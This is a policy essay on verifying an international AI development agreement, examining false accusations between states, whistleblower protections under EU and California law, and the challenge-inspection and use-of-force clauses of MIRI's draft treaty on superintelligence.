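Negotiators would not know most of the numbers these models need. Avenhaus and Krieger say that analysts can often estimate the players' gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all. They recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether a single detection probability could guide inspections in countries with very different incentives to cheat. The American statistician Carl Bennett complained that officials wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". For AI, even the technical numbers are uncertain.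 *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that monitors could detect a data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips, but it bases that estimate on one analysis.

The numbers may also change during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding computing power. The later a country secretly restarted, the faster it would advance and the less time its rival would have to respond. In one example, cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring for 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The cost includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the danger of exposing secrets. Governments will presumably be less willing to wait for a second source or the accused state's reply as the time to respond shrinks.

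The accuser model is also fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time in the version that fines only charges judged baseless.

| Assumption | Honest accuser files if the fine is below | Pretextual accuser gives up if the fine is above | Fines that deter only the pretextual accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 28.6 | 5.4 | About 5.5 to 28 |
| Investigators confirm only half of true charges | 5.9 | 5.2 | About 5.3 to 5.8 |
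| Reviewers favour the pretextual accuser | 4.8 | 32.7 | None |
| Political gain is 20 instead of 4 | 28.6 | 32.7 | None |

When inspections are inconclusive, an honest accuser risks a fine even if the charge is true, which leaves almost no range of useful fines. This is a serious problem for AI, where a violator may be able to delete the evidence before inspectors arrive.

Biased reviewers are worse. In the third row, they fine 60% of the honest accuser's unconfirmed charges but only 10% of the pretextual accuser's, which could happen if a council of governments voted on penalties and the pretextual accuser had more allies. Any fine between 4.8 and 32.7 would then deter the honest accuser but not the pretextual one. Having no fine would be better under such a council.

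The most important weakness is that B, the political gain, can be very large. In this example no fine works once B exceeds about 17.6. If reviewers became so accurate that they fined only 2% of the honest accuser's unconfirmed charges, the limit would rise to about 85. But a government that wants to justify an invasion, as Russia did with its charges about Ukrainian laboratories, may value the accusation far more than that. It can also refuse to pay or leave the agreement, so the largest effective penalty is whatever it would lose by leaving.

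Reducing the political gain B may therefore be more effective than raising the fine F. If B fell below 0.8, the pretextual accuser in the example would not file even without a fine. Managed access and a confidential first stage both reduce B, but only for accusers who use the official procedure.

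## Insider reports: protecting good faith and penalising knowing falsehood

A fine large enough to deter a government from making false accusations would ruin an engineer who reported in good faith, so an AI agreement can't simply apply the accuser model's penalties to employees. It still needs employees to speak up, because a forbidden training run can look just like permitted work from outside the building. Inside, people have to schedule the job, prepare the data and replace failed chips, and some of them will know what the run is for.

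Employees have often exposed company fraud, which is also hard to see from outside. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites a study of 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, more than auditors, the media or the financial regulator did. The figure leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

### How an insider differs from a government

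A government usually observes a suspected project from outside but can combine many sources. An insider may have read the training logs and still know only one part of the project. For example, an engineer who finds 10,000 chips running a job under a false name may not know that her company has already declared the job to inspectors.

The insider also risks much more. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help.

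Insiders can have bad motives too, such as a grudge or a wish to avoid dismissal. But they risk more by complaining than companies do, and the EU's procedures for complaints about AI developers allow for this. The European Commission lets insiders report anonymously, while a company that builds on another firm's model must identify itself and give reasons for its complaint. A state that accuses another state should have to do the same, because it doesn't face an insider's risk of losing a job.

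### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to write into national law minimum protections for people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work. They can report inside the organisation or directly to a public authority.

To qualify for protection, a person needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when she reported it. The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that this test protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who deliberately lie. A reasonable suspicion is enough, but unsubstantiated rumour and hearsay are not. An engineer who reports a suspicious job record would therefore keep her protection even if the job turned out to be legal, while a colleague who only repeated gossip would not be protected.

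Protection does not depend on motive. An engineer who reports a real violation because she hates her manager has the same rights as one who acts from conscience. This makes sense because the report is equally useful, and if motive mattered, an employer could turn every case into an argument about the employee's character.

The authority must keep the insider's name confidential, along with anything else that could identify her. It can disclose her identity only where the law requires this for an investigation or court case, including to protect the accused's right to a defence. It must normally warn her first. The accused keeps the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see the file. Protecting the insider's identity can conflict with these rights, as it does in UN inquiries.

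The directive also reverses the burden of proof on retaliation. An employee has to show only that she reported and then suffered harm, not that the report caused the harm. The employer must then prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The Whistleblowing International Network's *Implementing the EU Directive on Whistleblowing* criticises that wording as loose enough to excuse reprisals, and recommends requiring employers to show clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason.

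Finally, member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information and provide for compensation to those they harm. The preamble adds that these penalties should not be so heavy that they deter honest reports. Because the person must have known the information was false, an allegation that investigators can't confirm, or even one that they disprove, is not enough for a penalty.

### Reporting breaches of the EU AI Act

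The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that develop general-purpose models. Insiders can send evidence of a breach to the EU's AI Office through an anonymous inbox, where officials can also ask them follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. When the tool opened, its users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, as eucrim explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

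On the same day, the AI Office gained powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). These powers let officials test an insider's claim with evidence that doesn't come from her. For example, the Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so if an employee reported an undeclared model above that level, officials could ask for the company's training records.

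The procedure has limits. Officials have three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell the insider what they are doing about her report. The cluster in the earlier Colossus example could finish a forbidden run in one month. An employee in San Francisco could use the inbox, but if she were fired for reporting, a French or German court would struggle to get her job back.

### California's SB 53

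California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, SB 53, takes a similar approach but protects fewer people. The table compares the directive with the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025).

| | EU directive | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief required | Reasonable grounds to believe the report is true | Reasonable cause to believe it reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law |
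| People protected | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer at work | For catastrophic dangers, employees responsible for serious safety risks |
| Retaliation | Employee shows a report and harm; employer must justify its action | Employee shows that the report contributed to the harm; employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
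| Knowingly false reports | Member states must provide penalties | No special penalty |

Employees in California face a harder first step in a retaliation case, but their employers then face a stricter test. Other employees can still report breaches of the law under the state's general rules. A "catastrophic" danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who found an undeclared training run might not know whether it would ever cause that much harm.

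LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law requires large developers to let safety staff report anonymously inside the company if they act in "good faith", but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause". An employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause could lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. LawAI also notes that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.002% of the company's annual revenue.

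Neither law clearly covers employees who talk to private safety groups. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that the researchers deny going beyond their jobs and that one had been a contact for an independent evaluator. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But SB 53 lists government authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients, not private evaluators. An AI agreement that relied on outside evaluators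 would need to name them as protected recipients.

### Do protection, rewards and penalties work?

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested whistleblower protection in a laboratory game. One participant played an employer who could break the rules, another an employee who could report it, and a third a prosecutor who could investigate. Some employees were unproductive, so the employer wanted to dismiss them whether or not they reported anything. If reporting protected them from dismissal, these employees had a reason to invent a report.

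The researchers compared having no protection with three kinds of protection. The first covered everyone who reported, the second covered employees whose reports led to an investigation, and the third covered only those whose reports an investigation confirmed. All three made employees more willing to report real misconduct. But when every report earned protection, false reports made prosecutors less responsive, and employers behaved no better than they did without protection. Requiring confirmation led to substantially fewer unfounded reports and less misconduct.

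Copying the last version directly would be a mistake, because a developer might delete its logs before investigators arrived, and an honest employee would then lose her protection. The experiment better supports funding investigators, since protection did little to deter misconduct when prosecutors ignored reports. The experiment also made every report look plausible to the prosecutor, whereas a real authority could reject the worst ones immediately.

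Official statistics are harder to interpret. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention that a US labour agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. The cases were complaints about retaliation, so a dismissal doesn't show that the employee's original warning was false.

Rewards seem to increase reporting a lot. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study of 216 frauds, in which employees revealed 41% of frauds where such a reward was available and 14% where it was not. Some of the gap may come from differences between industries, since the Act mostly affects companies that do business with the government.

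Butler and colleagues avoid that problem in their experiment by assigning the rewards themselves. Participants formed firms of three, and a manager could break the law to benefit the firm at the expense of six people playing the public. Employees could report the manager, in some versions at a cost and in others for a net gain. The rewards significantly increased reporting. In some versions, the public could also send reporters a smiling or frowning face. This feedback encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when they did not. A secret training run does no visible harm, so anonymity would probably help insiders report one.

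The evidence on penalties for lying is weaker. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino write in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. Their model implies that when retaliation is severe, informants need larger rewards, which call for tougher penalties for fraud. This would be hard to apply in an AI agreement, because an engineer who might go to prison for reporting would need a very large reward. That reward would also attract liars, and a liar who had moved abroad might escape any penalty.

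### How a government could use an insider

One of the most damaging insider reports of recent decades was a false claim about Iraqi weapons. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Powell also cited other human sources, one of whom American intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. In 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

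The exiles who exposed Iran's nuclear programme had a similar motive and were right, so motive would not have shown which story was true. Checking al-Janabi's access would have helped, because he had lost his job at the suspected site in 1995, around the time he claimed the secret work began. UN inspectors searched the site three days after Powell's speech and found nothing to support the claim.

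A government could plant an informant in an AI company, although none needed to plant al-Janabi. It might pay an employee to make an accusation, or give forged documents to a sincere employee. The accused state could send inspectors a false informant whose story they would quickly disprove, so that they would doubt the next real one. A government could also exploit an honest report by announcing the informant's cautious suspicion as fact.

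### How a secretariat could screen a report

An agreement's secretariat, its permanent staff, should receive insider reports directly rather than through the accusing government. It would first check whether the informant had access to what she describes. Staff could ask what she saw herself and what she heard from others, and request details that only somebody with her job would know. They could compare her answers with the site's existing declarations without contacting her employer.

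Some claims will fail on arithmetic. Suppose she says that 20,000 H100 chips secretly trained a model for eight hours a night over 30 nights. At 40% utilisation, that comes to:

20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 864,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 7% of a 10²⁶ cap. Even if she were honest and right about every fact, the run would be legal unless it was part of a larger one.

Next, the secretariat needs corroboration from a source that neither the insider nor the accuser controls, such as power records or chip logs. It should also ask whether any government has paid her or given her documents. The answer should affect which evidence counts as independent, but not whether she is protected. If she got a photograph from the accuser's intelligence service, that service can't use it to confirm her story.

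The accuser should never learn the insider's name, even if its accusation depends on her, because it could coach her, expose her for publicity or recruit her as a spy. To hide her from the accused as well, inspectors could request logs from several clusters, or wait for a routine visit if the evidence would survive the delay. If nothing corroborates her report, the secretariat could use it to justify questions but not a finding of noncompliance.

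If an insider's report turns out to be false, a review panel should decide whether the insider knew it was false. The accused state's courts should not decide this, because a guilty government could use them to convict an honest insider. If a government arranged the lie, that government should bear most of the bad-faith penalty.

### When the insider's own state calls it treason

Whistleblower laws offer the least protection in government and national security work, where an AI agreement would need it most. The EU directive leaves national security to member states and doesn't override their laws on classified information. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the atomic tests in Nevada, which killed people, were also lawful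 federal activity. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden training run could classify it, making it a crime to report.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of its secret weapons work to the Sunday Times in 1986. Before publishing, the newspaper had a nuclear physicist question him, which helped to establish that his story was credible but could not protect him. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

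An agreement could bar members from punishing anyone for reporting to the secretariat, and the draft AI treaty has whistleblower and asylum clauses. A state that is breaking its commitments on AI may break this one too, or find another charge on which to prosecute the engineer who reported it. Asylum might save her but leave her relatives behind. It would also make her dependent on the country that takes her in, so a neutral country would be a better host than the state making the accusation.

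Routine interviews could reduce the risk, since inspectors would ask everyone at a site the same questions and nobody would have to volunteer. But the interviews would have to be private. In early 2003, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. Some governments took this as a sign that they were hiding weapons, but after the invasion investigators found that Iraq had no stockpiles.

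## A draft treaty on superintelligence, tested against a bad-faith accusation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is one of the few proposals for an AI agreement detailed enough for a reader to trace a false accusation through it clause by clause. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published this draft treaty in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. They offer the text as an example for governments to revise. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,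 and presents many of the draft's numbers as guesses.

The draft would protect the United States and China well against unwanted inspectors, but much less well against sabotage or attack by an accuser acting in bad faith.

### The limits and the council

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the Colossus example. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the draft's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, which can include cameras, power meters and reruns of declared jobs.

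Either country's inspectors can withhold approval for a medium-sized training run, and the draft doesn't require them to give a reason. A government that only wanted to slow a rival's permitted research could do so without making an accusation.

An Executive Council governs the treaty. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates monitoring and keeps the records, but either Council member can veto its decisions. Other states can join the treaty without joining the Council. The drafters argue that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small Council can change the rules faster.

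### A false charge against an inference centre

Suppose American officials want to learn how a Chinese company runs its models so cheaply. The company has a declared data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, which it uses only for inference. Its power use stays flat all night, although most of its users are asleep. The real reason is that it processes business documents overnight. The officials suspect as much, but they accuse China of training a forbidden model there. (China could make the same kind of charge against an American centre.)

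| Step | Deadline | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| China acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | The accuser can complain without any minimum of evidence |
| China explains the activity | 5 days | The accused can answer vaguely |
| The Council considers the case | None | Either member can stall |
| The Council votes on a challenge inspection | None | Either member can refuse |
| China admits the inspectors | 24 hours after the Council's decision | The accused can delete data, and the accuser can look for secrets |
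| The Council decides whether a violation occurred | None | Either member can probably block a finding |

The chemical treaty allows 10 days for an explanation. The drafters chose five days because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. By their estimate, 10,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. If the charge were true, the run could be over before China had to acknowledge the complaint, and the centre could have finished five such runs by the time inspectors entered on day six.

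An accuser can also request an inspection without asking questions first. But the site has 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the Council would have to agree to the inspection within about four hours of the run's start for inspectors to arrive before the run ended.

An innocent China would have a much better defence than most states accused in earlier cases, because the centre is already under continuous monitoring. The Technical Body would have the declared jobs and the results of any reruns. It must also give the United States and China everything it receives, so American officials would already have records that explained the flat power use. Other governments might not have those records, because the draft guarantees them in full only to the two powers. The United States could therefore keep repeating the charge to countries that had no way to check it.

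The accuser might also try to get the centre shut down. If the Technical Body judges that its methods can't give enough assurance about a site, the owner must switch the chips off. An accuser who raised enough doubt about the monitoring could get 10,000 chips switched off without anyone finding a violation. China could probably veto the Technical Body's decision, but a veto would make China look guilty.

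If the Council did approve an inspection, the draft would provide some good protections against spying. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body keeps lists of acceptable people to give them a starting point. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But while the site prepares for the inspection, officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles leaving it, and the text doesn't exclude the accuser's own officials, who might find an engineer's laptop more valuable than the inspection itself.

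The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. The cap wouldn't matter much to the United States or China, since each can refuse every inspection anyway. It might protect a third country from harassment, but the Council can raise it without that country's consent.

### Why a council of two cannot judge its own members

The drafters say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they left out its most important feature. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused has no vote. The draft instead requires every Council member, including the accused, to agree to the inspection.

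Copying the chemical treaty's rule more closely wouldn't solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Rule for a two-member Council | If the charge is false | If the charge is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve, as in the draft | The accused refuses | The accused refuses |
| Only the accuser votes | Inspection | Inspection |
| Neither votes | No decision | No decision |
| Inspection unless both vote to stop it | Inspection | Inspection |

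In each row, the result is the same whether the charge is true or false. The accuser will nearly always vote for its own request, and an accused state with secrets to protect has reason to vote against it even if it is innocent, so only another party's vote could depend on the evidence.

The Council can admit more members, but under the present rule each would get a veto, which it could use to protect itself or an ally. Even now, the United States could block a Chinese request to inspect a data centre in Britain. A country without an ally on the Council would have no such protection, and it could not vote against an inspection that the United States and China had agreed on.

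The draft has no penalty for a state that knowingly makes a false charge. Members can complain that another state has misused force, but the text doesn't mention misuse of an accusation. It also doesn't provide for graded findings. The Council determines only whether there was a violation, then chooses a response, ranging from a reprimand to recommending force. If the Council does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the accused used its veto.

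One provision does make a false accusation less useful. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government looking for an excuse to leave would gain little if it lost those clusters. However, the other members might have to use force to make a great power comply.

### Force needs less agreement than an inspection

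Article XII of the draft treaty lets a state take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is violating the treaty to develop ASI, or is about to. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They should be a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the state doesn't need anyone's permission to act, so in the example the United States would not need China's consent to bomb the data centre, although it would need that consent to inspect it.

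The draft doesn't define credible evidence, so each government would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for NIPP, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. An official who already believed this might sincerely consider a flat power curve credible evidence.

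A less noticeable clause in Article II makes an attack even easier to justify. It presumes that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is aimed at creating ASI. This is reasonable, because otherwise every violator could deny having that aim. But combined with Article XII, it means that a government could justify an attack with evidence of a training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The disputes over utilisation in the Colossus example would then be about whether one nuclear power could legally attack another.

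The draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing broader military aims, but it doesn't mention commercial advantage. An attack meant to damage a rival's AI industry would still break the rule that these actions serve only to prevent ASI, but somebody would have to prove the motive. The attacker must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the targets and sets conditions for stopping. The attacker doesn't have to publish its evidence or give it to the Technical Body, so it could change its account later.

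The Council reviews each action afterwards. The attacker presumably keeps its vote, so it could block any criticism. The attack might also have destroyed the logs that would have shown the centre was innocent. Members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the draft's conditions, but a government that knew the charge was false would hardly feel bound.

### Why the drafters accept these risks

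The drafters think that states would use force in self-defence whatever a treaty said, and that clear threats deter violations better than vague ones. Writing rules for the use of force into the treaty also lets them set some limits on it. They believe that one country's success in building ASI could kill everyone, so they don't want a violator to be able to veto a response. Russia's protection of Syria is good evidence that a veto could block one.

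Their argument about speed is less convincing. By their own estimates, 1,000 H100s would need almost 12 days to reach the limit, which leaves time for a technical panel to give a quick opinion before anyone attacks. With 100,000 H100s, a run would take less than three hours. No panel could act that fast, but an air strike probably couldn't either, and by the time it came the developer might have copied the finished model elsewhere. Waiting a day or two for a preliminary opinion would therefore often do little harm, though the delay might matter if the violator was about to start a second, more dangerous run.

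*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* notes another difference from nuclear weapons: a misaligned ASI would kill its makers too. If every government believed this, none would want to build one, and a larger share of accusations would be mistakes or pretexts. But a model just above 10²⁴ FLOP would be far from superintelligence and still commercially useful, so some states would be tempted to cheat a little.

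The draft also has the United States and China run their own verification efforts alongside the Technical Body. The drafters doubt that either country would trust anyone else's conclusions, and they note that giving an international body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented. Hiding a violation from two separate efforts is also harder than hiding it from one. The drawback is that each power would have evidence nobody else could check, as with the American charge about Lop Nur.

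### Insiders under the draft treaty

The whistleblower clauses are more generous than the EU's or California's. They cover employees, suppliers, public officials and others who report credible information in good faith, along with relatives and close associates at risk. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them over a report, cancel their visas or enforce contracts that would silence them. Members must offer insiders and their families asylum and help them travel safely. The drafters considered payments for reports but left them out because they might look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. They don't propose a penalty for lying.

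Two of the draft treaty's clauses conflict. The Technical Body must protect an insider's identity, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese training run, China would be entitled to read her report. Even with her name removed, the details might identify her. Sharing the report would help an accused state answer the accusation, but it would also give insiders a good reason not to come forward.

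Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower is a violation, but the Council would have to rule on it, and the whistleblower's government would have a vote. The draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee her interviews with foreign officials. Iraqi scientists in 2003 had good reason to fear speaking in front of a witness, and an AI researcher might feel the same.

A better rule would exempt insider reports from automatic sharing. The Technical Body could use these reports to choose which records to check, then share those records.

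### Inspections without an accuser

A treaty can reduce the problem of false accusations by relying less on accusations. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's arms control project, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. The MIRI draft fits neither group well, because it is open to every country but gives two countries most of the control.

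Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. However, their data cover what treaties contained, not whether anyone believed the inspectors. Russia dismissed the findings on Syria, but they may have been more convincing to undecided governments than an accusation from Washington would have been.

Their most useful proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. A government then couldn't choose the target or time the charge to suit a trade negotiation, and a violator's allies would find it harder to discourage accusers. In the example, the flat power curve might have triggered an inspection months earlier, and everyone would have known about the documents.

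At the error rates in the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, automatic triggers would cause 65 inspections, 49 of them at compliant sites. This would be tolerable if the inspections were brief and routine, but not if each exposed trade secrets. Triggers also wouldn't find a hidden data centre that sent no data to the monitors, so somebody would still have to report it.

Regular audits are another option. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China could slow AI by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for futuristic verification technology. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

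An auditor who worked at a company all year would know what its normal activity looked like and could answer many accusations in an afternoon. But comprehensive access would also be useful to a spy, so a state would need to trust the auditors before letting them in. Auditing the major companies also wouldn't detect a secret military project.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looked for AI equivalents. The agency compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with information from elsewhere, including public sources, so an error or lie in one source can show up as a conflict with another.

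She considers a public database, modelled on one at the IAEA, the most feasible AI equivalent. The agency's software collects news, research papers, company announcements and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without any government's permission. If the Chinese company had advertised overnight document processing for a year, anyone could find the advertisement and see that the explanation predated the accusation. Such a database would be weaker against a state that planted false stories or kept a project entirely secret.

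Krawec considers detailed hardware inventories much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them. The MIRI draft would create such a body and require states to update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days. An inspector could then count the chips to disprove a charge that a site had secretly doubled in size.

### Who could supply the technical findings

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals, but it is poorly equipped to judge such an accusation. The General Assembly set it up to summarise existing research in regular reports, and only on non-military AI. It has no inspectors and no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so it would be unlikely to accept the panel's ruling on an American training run.

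The panel could still help with general questions, such as how often inference centres use steady power overnight or what range of utilisation is realistic for a large run. If it published those figures before a dispute, neither side could easily choose the assumptions that suited it. Deciding what happened in one building would require a different mandate and staff who could handle secrets.

Krawec found no initiative focused on AI verification in the UN or the wider system of international organisations. She suggests starting a research programme, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China might distrust the results because it is not an OECD member. Likewise, the United States would probably distrust results from the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

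The Technical Body in the MIRI draft would have better access than any of these, but it wouldn't be independent enough to judge its two most powerful members. Those two countries appoint its Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. Dismissal needs consensus, so neither could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could refuse to renew the appointment. A Director-General who hoped for a second term would have a reason to avoid blaming either country. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that pressure.

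Staff might also hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A technical body would probably have to pay far more than existing inspectorates do and stop its staff from moving straight to a company they had investigated or one of its rivals.

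The United States and China could begin before they agree on any such body. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts and recommend preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Experts from the two countries could run training and inference jobs on the same test cluster to see which measurements distinguish them. If they found that flat overnight power use does not distinguish training from inference, the accusation in the example would be much harder to make.
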